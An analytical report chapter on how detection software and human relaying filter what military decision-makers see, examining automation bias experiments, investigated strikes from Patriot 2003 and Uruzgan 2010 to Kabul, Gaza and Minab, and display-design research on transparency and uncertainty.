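chance that both miss = chance that the software misses × chance that the person misses what the software missed

If the software's errors and the person's errors are independent, the chance that the person misses something the software missed is the person's usual miss rate. Filtering can push that chance much higher. In an invented example, a child is near a target on 100 occasions and the software fails to flag the child on 20 of them. A screener who watched the whole feed without software would miss 30% of the children.

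| What the screener does | Share of the software's 20 misses that the screener also misses | Children nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| Watches the whole feed, with independent errors | 30% | 6 |
| Watches the whole feed, but finds the same children hard to see | 60% | 12 |
| Has the whole feed, but relaxes when there is no alert | 80% | 16 |
| Sees only the images that the software flagged | 100% | 20 |

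Even a perfect screener who sees only the flagged images cannot find any of the 20 children the software missed. If the screener also wrongly dismisses a tenth of the 80 correct alerts, the number of missed children rises to 28, eight more than the software would have missed by itself.

A person's agreement with an alert is also weaker evidence when software has selected what the person sees. Suppose that 1 in 20 men carrying a long object has a rifle and the rest have tools, and that the software labels 90% of rifles and 10% of tools as rifles. When it reports a rifle, there is a 32% chance that the man has one. If a screener with the same error rates studies the video independently, without seeing the label, and also reports a rifle, the chance rises to 81%.

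Now suppose that the screener receives only the label and the single frame with the highest score for "rifle". If the object is a shovel, this is the frame in which the software rated it most like a rifle. The screener might then agree with 95% of the correct labels and 70% of the wrong ones, so agreement would raise the probability that the label is correct only from 32% to 39%. In either case, the commander may hear that the software and an analyst both identified a rifle.

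### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating the Patriot air-defence system shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. Patriot tracks objects in the sky by radar, and its software classifies them. An operator must authorise each engagement in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, considers this mode reasonable for intercepting nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and the software is much more likely to misclassify something. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but Hawley writes that it came to trust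 the mode too much after Patriot used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the system had identified the jet as a type of missile used to destroy air defences. In an error of commission, the crew fired on the system's recommendation, believing they were defending their outpost, and killed both men on board.

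Commanders then tried to give people another chance to check targets by having units put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready. Later, radar interference produced a false missile track. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He only wanted the units to prepare, but they were still in automatic mode, so making the launchers ready allowed the system to fire, and it destroyed a US Navy F-18.

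Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the units were in or forgot under pressure. A later Army board recommended reprimanding the director because he had not stopped the missile in flight. Hawley considered that unfair, since the crews in both cases had done what the Army had trained them to do.

Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign hit friendly aircraft. Eleven is too few to give a reliable error rate, but Hawley had already warned colleagues about the automatic mode in 1992. After the shootdowns, a general asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

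Other air-defence crews have a similar job. Bode and Watts (2021) examined 28 air-defence systems in *Meaning-less Human Control* and concluded that automation had moved operators from active control to passive supervision. In their view, this leaves people with "minimal but impossibly complex roles", because they do little most of the time and must then judge the machine's decision very quickly.

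Drone crews usually have more time and more to look at than the Patriot operators, who worked from radar tracks and had little time to decide, with a possible missile on its way to them. A Reaper crew may watch a truck for hours, can see the people around it and is in no danger itself. But the crew has to judge from people's appearance and behaviour whether they are civilians, because civilians on the ground carry nothing comparable to the equipment meant to identify friendly military aircraft automatically. Failures in that identification system contributed to the Patriot shootdowns.

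As drone software filters more, a drone operator's job becomes more like a Patriot crew's. An operator who receives one still image, a label and a score, and has a minute to decide, has little more information than a Patriot crew.

### Distrust, training and unaided mistakes

Rejecting a correct display can also kill people. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, did not trust the identification and rejected it.

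In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that decisions by procurement officials and contractors during software development were central to both the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns, although he accepts that human error also played a part. If he is right, too much or too little trust alone does not explain either case.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups in their experiment rejected correct AI advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice. They count rejections of correct advice in 44% of the cadets' trials and 45% of the public's. These figures are probably much too high. Only about half of the trials included correct advice, so 44% would mean that the cadets rejected almost nine in ten correct suggestions. The count appears to include people who were right from the start and so had no reason to switch. The experiment is therefore better evidence about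 accepting bad advice than about rejecting good advice.

People who know a little about AI may be more easily swayed by its advice than those who know the least or the most. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries the same aircraft task. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25% for people with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, switching was not always a mistake, since the advice was right about half the time. Very few participants knew much about AI, with only 25 answering both quiz questions on the subject correctly.

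Expertise in the task itself may protect people better. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers, who had little reason to check the AI's advice carefully. Studies in which experts did realistic versions of their own work found much weaker evidence of bias, or none.

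CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes that a system's interface can contribute to automation bias even in highly trained users such as pilots. Training can also teach the wrong habit, as when the Army taught Patriot crews to trust the automatic mode. Breaking Defense quotes Hawley's view that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever formal authority the crew has.

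People also make many of these mistakes without software. In the robot experiment, participants were wrong in 28% of trials in the laboratory and 35% online before the robot had said anything. The student pilots without alerts missed 8% of the faults when they were busy and 11% of the camouflaged targets when they were not. A screener three hours into a watch might miss more, so a detector that makes people somewhat careless could still save lives if it catches enough of what they would have missed. But a detector that finds only vehicles and weapons doesn't help an operator find civilians, and it can make the operator less likely to notice them.

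## What do investigated strikes show about filtered information?

Researchers running an experiment know the right answer and can count how often people miss it, but investigators of a real strike have to work out what the cameras recorded, what the person who ordered the attack knew, and how the two differed. Investigators rarely publish enough for outsiders to check their conclusions.

The main exception is the investigation of the strike in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, on 21 February 2010. Major General Timothy McHale's report is about 2,000 pages long and includes 57 interviews and a transcript of the drone crew's conversation. Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, describes it as the only public record of a military drone crew at work during a live operation. In this case, people did almost all of the filtering by deciding what to pass on and how to word it.

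### From "children" to "possible children"

The three vehicles that US helicopters attacked were carrying more than 30 civilians from poor villages in Daikundi province. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* mentions men hoping for work in Iran, students, shopkeepers, and people going to medical appointments or to visit relatives. Most were Hazaras, whom the Taliban had long persecuted, and they travelled together for safety.

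US special forces and Afghan troops had landed at about 3 a.m. near the village of Khod to search for a bomb factory. They soon intercepted radio messages calling on Taliban fighters to gather and attack them. At 4:54 the crew of a US gunship found the vehicles five or six kilometres from the nearest troops. The ground commander's controller replied that "those vehicles are bad" and said they would have to work on getting enough to attack. Holder points out that nothing connected the vehicles to the messages except that they were in the same area.

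The gunship's infrared sensors showed hot spots in the trucks but not who the passengers were, so its crew asked for a Predator drone to take a closer look. At 5:29 the Predator's sensor operator noticed cold patches on the passengers' chests. The pilot said that men in the area wrapped weapons in their clothes so that nobody could identify them, and after that the Predator crew could take even the lack of a visible weapon as a sign that the men were hiding one.

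In Derek Gregory's reconstruction on Geographical Imaginations, the crew thought they saw a man with a rifle at 5:34, and the screeners in Florida reported a "possible weapon". The pilot immediately passed this on. Two minutes later the screeners reported at least one child near one of the vehicles, and then two. The sensor operator swore, asked where, and doubted that anyone would have children out at that hour. The pilot complained that the screeners had not said "possible child". At 5:38 he told the controller about a possible rifle in one vehicle and "two possible children" in another.

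The screeners had apparently been unsure about the rifle but not about the children. After the pilot relayed their reports, both sounded equally doubtful, and the commander could not tell that the screeners and the crew disagreed. The pilot told investigators that he called something "possible" when a screener reported it and the crew were not sure. That is reasonable when a crew reports its own view, but here it blended the screeners' judgement with the crew's. He could have said that the screeners saw two children and the crew did not.

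The exact wording of the screeners' messages remains in some doubt. An intelligence sergeant read them into the record, and none of those about children included the word "possible". Gregory notes that it is impossible to know whether the sergeant read them word for word, and the sergeant later maintained that everything had been "possible" before the attack.

At 5:40 the screeners described a man helping a child into one of the vehicles. At about the same time, the crew saw what looked like people wrestling in the back of a truck. Without consulting the screeners, the pilot reported the "potential use of human shields". It isn't clear whether both descriptions refer to the same event, but if they do, the pilot mistook a man helping a child for evidence of a Taliban tactic.

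At 7:38 the pilot mentioned the children again, reporting 21 men of military age, no women and two possible children. The controller asked whether they were teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator guessed about 12, the pilot said early teens, and the screeners agreed that they were adolescents, then reduced the number to one. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was "just as dangerous", although the screeners had not mentioned weapons in the children's hands when they first reported them.

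The screeners made serious mistakes too. They had reported no women, but observers saw women in the wreckage within six minutes of the attack. When the passengers stopped to pray at dawn, the screeners and the crew both identified weapons, but according to Holder there were none. Passing on everything the screeners in Florida reported would have given the commander a better account of the children, but not an accurate account of the whole group.

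### Messages that grew and messages that stopped

Other reports became more alarming the further they were relayed from the video. At 5:36, two minutes after the crew reported one possible rifle, the log at the special forces headquarters in Kandahar recorded 43 to 55 people in two groups "carrying weapons". It described this as a positive identification from the surveillance aircraft.

The helicopter crews then heard that they would face 35 to 50 Taliban fighters and trucks with heavy weapons. Nobody had identified a heavy weapon in the vehicles. The only earlier log entry to mention heavy weapons was about fighters approaching from the south, and it was made before anyone had seen the three vehicles. Gregory could not establish how the phrase came to be applied to the vehicles. The crews also set out believing that the ground troops were already in a fight, because headquarters had passed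 on a precautionary request for air support as an emergency call.

Shortly before 7:00, two US fighter jets flew over the area and the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. At 7:10 the chief screener wrote that the vehicles seemed to be "evading the area". The drone crew's intelligence coordinator answered that they might be flanking, or circling round to attack from the side. The screener replied that they were too far from the troops for that. Her assessment may have been the most important message, but the pilot never passed it to the controller.

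The commander had some idea that the vehicles might be leaving. At 7:08 the controller had suggested that they were either flanking or heading west to avoid contact, and the pilot had answered that he couldn't yet tell. But the commander was not told that analysts who had tracked the vehicles on a digital map considered one explanation much more likely than the other. The chief screener did not know that her message had gone no further.

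The pilot defended his handling of the possible flanking as "the most conservative call" because it protected the troops on the ground. One of McHale's investigators objected that he would have understood "conservative" to mean holding fire. The pilot was worried about leaving soldiers exposed to an attack, while the investigator was worried about mistakenly killing the passengers.

Captain Brad Cowan, a military lawyer in Kandahar, began watching the Predator's video shortly after 8:00 and concluded that there were insufficient grounds for an airstrike. The vehicles were moving away, he saw nothing hostile, and a few rifles proved little in Afghanistan. He also reached the opposite conclusion to the controller's about the children, reasoning that in such a poor picture, anyone the screeners could recognise as a child must be fairly young.

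A colleague measured the straight-line distance from the vehicles to the troops as 12.8 km. The ground commander later said he had expected the vehicles to reach him in 15 to 20 minutes. Even if a straight road had existed, they would have had to average 38 to 51 km/h. They had rarely exceeded 16 km/h on these tracks, although they had recently sped up. One helicopter pilot estimated the journey at about three hours. The claim that an attack was imminent depended on the commander's estimate, and a map and the vehicles' recent speed would have been enough to question it.

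The officers in Kandahar decided to send Apache helicopters to stop and search the vehicles, but the ground commander didn't know this. Headquarters would normally have reached him by sending a chat message to the drone crew, who would then radio the controller, who would ask the commander to switch on a satellite phone. Meanwhile, the commander received more intercepted messages about fighters joining forces and heard that women and children were leaving nearby villages, which he took as a sign of an approaching attack. The other helicopters fired at about 8:45.

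Having the video did not always help. Colonel Gus Benton, who commanded the special forces headquarters at Bagram, watched the same feed and pressed for an attack because he believed the vehicles were still approaching Khod. An investigator later pointed out that a symbol in the corner of the video showed the vehicles heading southwest. "Okay, well I missed that," Benton answered. By the investigators' figures, the vehicles were about 5.5 km from the troops when the gunship first saw them and 15 km away when the helicopters attacked.

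### Would better information have stopped the attack?

McHale concluded that the crew's failure to pass on the screeners' assessments contributed directly to the deaths, and that those assessments could have prevented the strike. According to the Los Angeles Times account of his report, the crew led the commander to believe the vehicles held only armed insurgents. The transcript is somewhat more favorable to the crew, because the pilot did mention possible children and later an adolescent, but each message gave the commander less reason to stop.

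On the question of the vehicles' direction, the Air Force's own inquiry found that the pilot had acted responsibly by reporting their position and letting the commander decide whether they were flanking, since the commander knew the area and had other intelligence. This defence is weaker because the crew had also described the passengers' movement as "tactical" from the start, and the commander made his assessment without hearing the screeners' contrary view.

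Holder doubts that missing information explains the strike. In his reading, the controller and crew had decided early on that they wanted to attack, and spent nearly four hours looking for the three things that would make it permissible: weapons, men of military age and threatening movement. He says they treated each observation as a help or an obstacle to the strike, and that nobody in the transcript raised the possibility that the passengers were not Taliban. He does not suggest that the controller or crew knew the passengers were civilians.

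The exchange about the children supports his argument. After hearing the report, the controller asked a sensible question about age, then found a reason to disregard the answer. He might have disregarded a clearer report too. The screeners' view that the vehicles were leaving would have been harder to dismiss, because it contradicted the commander's reason for attacking. So would a lawyer's opinion that the attack was unjustified. But the commander believed he was about to be surrounded, and might not have waited even then.

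Investigators also could not determine what headquarters knew. The commander insisted that he had told Kandahar between 8:20 and 8:30 that he was about to attack, but the daytime duty officer insisted that he would have stopped the strike if he had heard this. The investigators' copy of the log of the commander's reports ended at 6:50, and nobody has explained why.

Village elders named 23 dead, and the US Army later made 23 compensation payments for deaths, but the military's investigation identified only 15 or 16 deaths. McHale found that the strike complied with the rules of engagement but went against the intent of an order meant to reduce civilian casualties. According to U.S. Forces Afghanistan, four officers received reprimands and two junior officers lesser warnings.

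### When the deciders could see the video

In Uruzgan, the commander relied on a radio summary. Two later US strikes suggest that giving the people in charge a live feed solves only part of the problem.

On 1 April 2018 a US drone attacked a pickup truck near El Burr in Somalia. US Africa Command announced that it had killed five terrorists and no civilians. Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam, were among the dead. The command admitted in April 2019 that civilians had died. Airwars (2018), a group that monitors civilian harm, says this followed a year of denials and lists two to four civilians reported killed.

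Nick Turse reported in The Intercept in 2023 that, according to a military inquiry, a drone team argued about how many people were in a truck and mistook a woman and child for one adult man. The team attacked on the basis of that wrong count. A later review of the drone's video found the woman and child, so the camera had recorded enough to correct the count. The inquiry still found that the team had followed the rules. The family and the military disagree about whether anyone should be held responsible.

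The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021 followed a suicide bombing at the city's airport three days earlier. A US strike team had intelligence that the next attacker might use a white Toyota Corolla, and followed one for about eight hours. The team watched the driver make several stops and load containers, which it took for explosives. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a US aid organisation, and reporters from The New York Times found that the containers held water. US Central Command acknowledged on 17 September that its missile had killed as many as ten civilians, including up to seven children.

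Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, published his findings that November. He found no violation of the law and blamed errors in carrying out the strike, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. The video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch. He accepted that a viewer who wasn't looking for a child could easily have missed this.

More surveillance may even have reinforced the team's mistake. Over eight hours, the team collected many observations that fitted a bomber, but nearly all also fitted an aid worker doing errands. The team interpreted each one in light of the same original tip, so the observations together were much weaker evidence than one would expect from so many. Steven Kwon, the president of Ahmadi's organisation, called the inquiry inadequate and said it left many questions unanswered.

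### An approved route that the drone crew did not have

On the night of 1 April 2024, an Israeli drone attacked three cars belonging to World Central Kitchen, a food charity, in Gaza. It hit them one after another within about five minutes and killed seven aid workers. The charity had agreed on its movements with the Israeli military.

The Israeli military published the findings of its inquiry four days later. According to the findings, the people conducting the strike had not received the details of the convoy's plan. The drone's operators had seen a gunman on one of the aid trucks earlier in the evening. After the trucks reached a warehouse, the operators believed that armed Hamas members had got into the cars, and they apparently mistook a bag for a gun. The cars had the charity's logo on their roofs, but the drone's night camera did not show it.

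The only identification designed for aircraft was thus useless to the crew at night, and other staff had the plan that could have made up for it. Even if better detection software had correctly marked the three cars and their passengers, it would not have shown the crew that the military had approved the journey.

The inquiry called the strike a grave mistake and a serious breach of procedure. The military dismissed two officers and maintained that its forces had not known they were attacking aid workers. Mark Binskin, a former Australian defence chief sent by his government to examine the case, also found no sign that the forces had knowingly attacked the charity. He thought the armed local guards with the convoy had probably added to the confusion. World Central Kitchen called for an independent investigation, arguing that the military could not credibly investigate itself.

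### The vehicle that Maven found

In the cases above, people overlooked or misread something. During the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in October 2019, software reportedly detected something people had missed, and two men died as a result.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) draws on Katrina Manson's book about Project Maven to describe an attack near Baghdadi's compound, close to the village of Barisha. Most of the US surveillance aircraft were watching the compound. Maven's software found a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had not seen, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat told NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and Barakat lost an arm.

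If this account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle. The detection gave the commander a reason to look at the vehicle but did not show whether the men in it were fighters. During a raid, soldiers may have only moments to judge whether an approaching vehicle is a threat, and an alert can reduce surprise without giving them more time to find out who is inside.

Shabibi calls this an "AI-powered attack", which may overstate the software's role because a person decided to fire, though the attack might not have happened without the alert. The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results, so the public cannot compare what the software detected with what the commander believed.

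### Minab and the note in another system

The attack on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 was a different kind of failure. The weapon was a cruise missile aimed at a site on a target list, so no drone crew or screener was watching a live feed on which they could have noticed children arriving. Iranian officials reported more than 150 deaths, most of them children.

The target database still listed the building as a military site. An analyst had recorded that its use had changed, but in a system that was not linked to the database. Planners could look up the target and find an entry that seemed complete, with no sign of the correction.

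Some people regard this as a human failure to maintain data. They say the entry was wrong before any software displayed it, and that the remedy is to connect the two systems and recheck old targets. Others blame over-confidence in the Maven Smart System. When a single map shows a long list of targets, they can all look recently checked, and fast planning leaves less time to find out whether they were. Palantir denies that its software was to blame.

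The two explanations are compatible, because the outdated entry explains why the site was on the list and confidence in the platform might explain why nobody questioned it. The second explanation needs more evidence about whether the planners selected this target through Maven, whether the screen showed the date of the last check, and whether the planners would have checked more carefully with their older tools.

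### Somalia before and after Maven

Individual cases cannot show whether detection software increases or reduces civilian deaths overall. Airwars has tried to find out by comparing strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. The counts appear in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026).

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
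|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths corresponds to the increase in strikes. If each strike had still killed 0.39 civilians on average, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The remaining 19 deaths reflect a higher average toll per strike, but with numbers this small, a few very deadly attacks could explain much of that increase.

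US policy changed at nearly the same time. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump had designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that lower-ranking commanders could now authorise strikes. Private contractors also took on a larger role. Each of these changes could have led to more strikes, more deaths per strike, or both, even without Maven.

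The timing makes it even harder to separate Maven's effect from that of the looser rules. Those rules were in force for about nine of the 24 months before Maven and for the whole period after it, so the before-and-after comparison includes much of their effect. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes involved AI. Analysts stopped using Maven's first detectors for a time, so the software is less likely to have caused the whole increase.

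Maven may still have contributed, since finding more targets faster was one of its aims. Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), the Intercept version of the article, concludes that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That conclusion is sound, but the figures don't show that Maven increased harm either. Palantir told the journalists that its technology was critical to protecting civilians. To test either claim, researchers would need to know which strikes used the software and compare them with similar strikes made without it under the same rules.

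### Where the information was lost

| Strike | What the sensors or records held | What the decider had | Where the difference arose | What remains disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uruzgan, 2010 | Children; vehicles driving away from the troops | "Possible children", then one adolescent; no word of the screeners' view that the vehicles were leaving | The drone crew's relay; the link between Kandahar and the commander | Whether fuller reports would have stopped the attack |
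| Somalia, 2018 | A woman and a child | A count that treated them as one man | Interpretation of live video | The number of civilian deaths; who was responsible |
| Barisha, 2019 | A vehicle that observers had missed | An alert about the vehicle | Unclear | Whether the men were civilians; what else the commander knew |
| Kabul, 2021 | A child, about two minutes before launch | A belief that the car held a bomb and that no children were nearby | Interpretation of live video | Whether the team should have seen the child |
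| Gaza, 2024 | An approved convoy plan; logos on the roofs | Night video without visible logos, and no plan | Between the staff who coordinated aid and the drone's operators | Whether the military's own inquiry was adequate |
| Minab, 2026 | A note that the site's use had changed | An outdated target entry | Between two unconnected systems | Whether confidence in Maven played a part |

These strikes are not a representative sample. They became public because people died and survivors, journalists or monitoring groups asked questions, sometimes for years. There is seldom a public inquiry when a commander cancels a strike because a screener spotted a child, or when nobody identifies a strike's victims. The table therefore can't show how often filtering causes or prevents a wrongful attack.

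Investigators also know the outcome of a strike when they review the video, and they can pause and replay it. A child who is obvious to them may have been a few moving pixels to someone watching live. Holder recommends that states publish transcripts and video from operations that went smoothly as well as those that went wrong. Such records could show whether crews routinely change "children" to "possible children", or whether the crew over Uruzgan was unusual.

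## Which display designs help operators judge for themselves?

In several of the investigated strikes, a better display might have shown the missing fact to the person deciding. But every item on a screen takes time to read and can hide another, so each addition needs a reason and some evidence that people use it well.

A display helps judgement if operators accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls this appropriate reliance and distinguishes it from agreement, since people who accept everything an accurate system suggests can get good results without using their own judgement. Evidence that operators trust a display or agree with it more often therefore doesn't show that it helps them judge.

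### Keeping the original video within reach

Operators should be able to switch from a filtered view to the unfiltered video with one action, such as a key press. The display should also show when a filter is on, for example with the count of omitted detections suggested earlier, so operators know there is something to look for.

Operators can press a key to see information they have already decided to check, but anything meant to prompt a check should be visible without a key press. In the rescue simulations described earlier, hurried operators missed advice because it was in a separate tab. A warning that people are near a target therefore belongs on the main view.

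The main drawbacks are the screen space and link capacity required. The key is also useless if the drone did the filtering itself and sent only thumbnails. The display should then tell the operator that the original is unavailable and only the thumbnail can be checked.

### Related facts side by side

The psychologist Christopher Wickens argued in his proximity compatibility principle that a display should place pieces of information close together if people have to combine them. People can then compare two things by eye instead of remembering one while they search for the other.

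Cummings and colleagues applied the principle to the panel where Shadow operators set the codes that identify their drone to friendly forces. The original panel showed the operator's codes and the codes the drone reported in separate areas. The redesign put each pair side by side, marked matches green and mismatches red, and made the panel about 25% smaller. The team also proposed placing a side view of the flight path below the map. In one example, the map alone suggested that the drone would cross closed airspace, but the side view showed it passing underneath. Both designs were proposals, so they illustrate the principle but don't show how much it helps.

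Displays should also show video and maps together. An operator needs video to see who is in a truck and a map to see how far it is from the nearest troops. A display can link the two by outlining the camera's view on the map and marking the truck in both. *Designing Decision and Collaboration Support Technology for Operators in Multi-UAV Operations Teams* (Almirao, da Silva and colleagues, 2007) also calls for the map to distinguish areas the drones had searched from areas they had not. In Uruzgan, a shared map with the vehicles' track and their distance from the troops would have shown everyone what one officer had to measure by hand.

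The link is only as accurate as the position data. If the drone's record of its camera direction is wrong by half a degree, a mark 3 km away shifts by about 26 metres, which may put it on a neighbouring house. Drawing the mark as a circle as wide as the likely error, rather than as a point, would show operators this uncertainty.

### Drawing on the video

Designers can also draw information directly on the video, such as road names, the outline of a school or boxes around objects that software has detected. These synthetic overlays save the operator from looking back and forth between screens, but they cover part of the picture.

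A label reading "armed person, 91%" might take up 160 by 20 pixels. In the 100-metre view from the earlier example, it would cover a strip about 8 metres long and 1 metre high. A child seen from an angle of 45 degrees is about 15 pixels tall in that view, so the label could hide the child completely. In the 1,000-metre view, the label would cover a strip about 80 metres long and 10 metres high.

Designers can avoid some of this by putting the text in the margin, joining it to the object with a thin line, and giving the operator one key that clears every mark. They can also draw fewer marks. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which Frame and colleagues compared two aids for people studying military scenes. One aid highlighted every person and vehicle. The other highlighted only the most relevant items, including less obvious ones such as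 weapons and gas canisters, and people identified the essential elements better with it.

Selective highlighting requires someone to decide beforehand what is relevant. If they choose only signs of a threat, highlighting a gas canister can draw the operator's attention away from a child standing beside it.

### Age, source and quality

Almirao and colleagues, working at MIT for Boeing, listed what an operator should see when a drone's software reports a possible target. The list includes the time of the discovery, which drone made it, the camera's angle and range, and how closely the object matches its supposed class. The operator should also be able to request a newer image. They based the list on an analysis of the operator's task before such a system existed, so it gives requirements rather than test results.

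An image's age matters because an old still can look just like a current one. A man walking at 5 km/h covers about 55 metres in 40 seconds. The outdated entry for the school at Minab also looked complete.

Yet showing the age of information can make decisions worse. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews an experiment in which people guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while software recommended route changes. When the software gave a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", participants chose better routes and were less complacent about its recommendations. Adding the time of the report, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour", cancelled the benefit. Participants who saw the time also reported more trust in the software than those who saw only the reason.

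The researchers suspected that the time was hard to interpret, because "1 hour" could mean that the report was an hour old or that the fog was an hour away. A display should therefore state what the age means for the decision, as in "Picture 40 seconds old, he could be 55 metres away". This takes more room than "40 s", so it makes sense mainly for things that move.

### Uncertainty in a form people can use

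Telling people how confident the software is sounds like an obvious improvement, but the experiments disagree about whether it helps.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. Software recommended one of the two and was right 75% of the time. About half of the students also saw whether it was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and learned that these labels meant 90% and 60%. They used the labels, agreeing more readily when confidence was high and taking longer when it was low. But overall they were no more accurate than students who saw no labels.

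McGuirl and Sarter had a better result in 2006 with pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw the software's current confidence were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. The two experiments probably had different results because low-confidence advice was less accurate in the pilots' experiment. It was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting it was usually correct. The students' low-confidence advice was still right 60% of the time, so a student with no other information should have accepted it.

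So a confidence figure is useful when it changes what the operator should do. In the earlier example, the thresholds were 1% for a second look and 99% for an attack. A rise in confidence from 60% to 90% changes neither decision, although it may make the operator feel much surer.

Grades tied to an action, such as "look when free" and "look now", may work better than percentages. In some experiments, people did better with a three-step alarm ("ok", "potentially too high", "too high") than with a simple on/off one. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* suggests the extra step helped because people were also doing a second task and needed to know which alarms deserved their attention. Drone crews are usually in the same position. But in a simple task of judging whether coloured dots were mostly blue or orange, neither percentages nor odds such as 39 to 1 improved people's use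 of an aid.

An alert's urgency depends on more than probability. A possible child near a target that a crew is about to attack is more urgent than a parked truck the software is certain about. Grading alerts by urgency stops being useful if designers mark too many as urgent, and operators may never get to the alerts in the lowest grade. Almirao and colleagues proposed a second alert if the operator takes too long to look at the first.

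Detailed uncertainty information also takes time to absorb. In a 2014 experiment by Helldin and colleagues, people who saw a classifier's sensor accuracy and uncertainty classified more targets correctly, but they took longer and had a higher workload.

### Chen's transparency model

Jessie Chen, a US Army researcher, developed the best-known scheme for deciding what software should reveal about itself. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, set out three levels that parallel Endsley's levels of situation awareness:

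- Level 1 is what the software is doing and trying to achieve, for example "following the white truck".
- Level 2 is why, including the limits it is working within, for example "matched by shape and heading after it left the trees".
- Level 3 is what it expects to happen and how sure it is, for example "at the bridge in four minutes, but this may be a different truck".

Endsley's levels build on one another in a person's mind, whereas designers can include any of Chen's levels in a display without the others. The information in Chen's levels is mostly about the software and its task, so a display could fully explain how the software tracks a truck without showing anything about the passengers.

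Mercado and colleagues tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants directed several uncrewed vehicles while software recommended a main plan and a second choice. In three of every eight missions, the main plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. Each participant used three displays, one with level 1, one with levels 1 and 2, and one with all three levels, in an order that varied between participants. Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with uncertainty as a separate step.

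| Experiment | What the fuller displays added | Accuracy | Trust | Workload | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Reasons, then predictions with uncertainty | Rose | Rose | No increase | No increase |
| Stowers and colleagues | Predictions, then uncertainty | Highest with everything shown | Rose | No increase | Longer |
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | Reasons and predictions | Students accepted more correct advice but did not reject more wrong advice | Rose | Fell | Shorter |

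These are good results for a design change that requires no better sensors or algorithms. But the students did not reject wrong advice more often, which is a serious weakness if the advice concerns a strike. In several related experiments, fuller displays also made people more inclined to agree with the advice. In one from 2021, people with the fuller display rejected wrong advice less often than those without it.

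Mercado's participants rejected wrong plans most reliably with the fullest display, and they may have done better than the students because the software's errors had a different source. They could compare the software's reasons with facts such as the commander's intent, while the students had to spot a missing weather symbol or a miscalculated number in a chart within 25 seconds. If this is right, a drone display should show the software's reasoning mainly where the crew is likely to have information the software lacks, such as when local farmers irrigate their fields.

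Higher trust was not always a benefit. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) found that trust rose with transparency only up to a point, and that displaying uncertainty did not raise it further. This may be a good thing, because operators who can see how uncertain the software's output is should sometimes trust it less. All these experiments also involved choosing vehicles, routes or plans, which is quite different from deciding whether a blurred figure is a farmer.

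### Explanations that persuade without informing

An explanation can make a label more convincing without making it easier to check. In a tutoring task in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people accepted more of an AI's wrong answers when it gave written reasons. Highlighting the relevant passages had no significant effect. Experienced tutors accepted fewer wrong answers overall than paid online participants.

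*Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing the AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and resist it when it was wrong. But people who had to answer reflective questions about the AI's suggestions still tended to follow incorrect suggestions. An "Are you sure?" prompt before a strike is therefore unlikely to be much of a safeguard.

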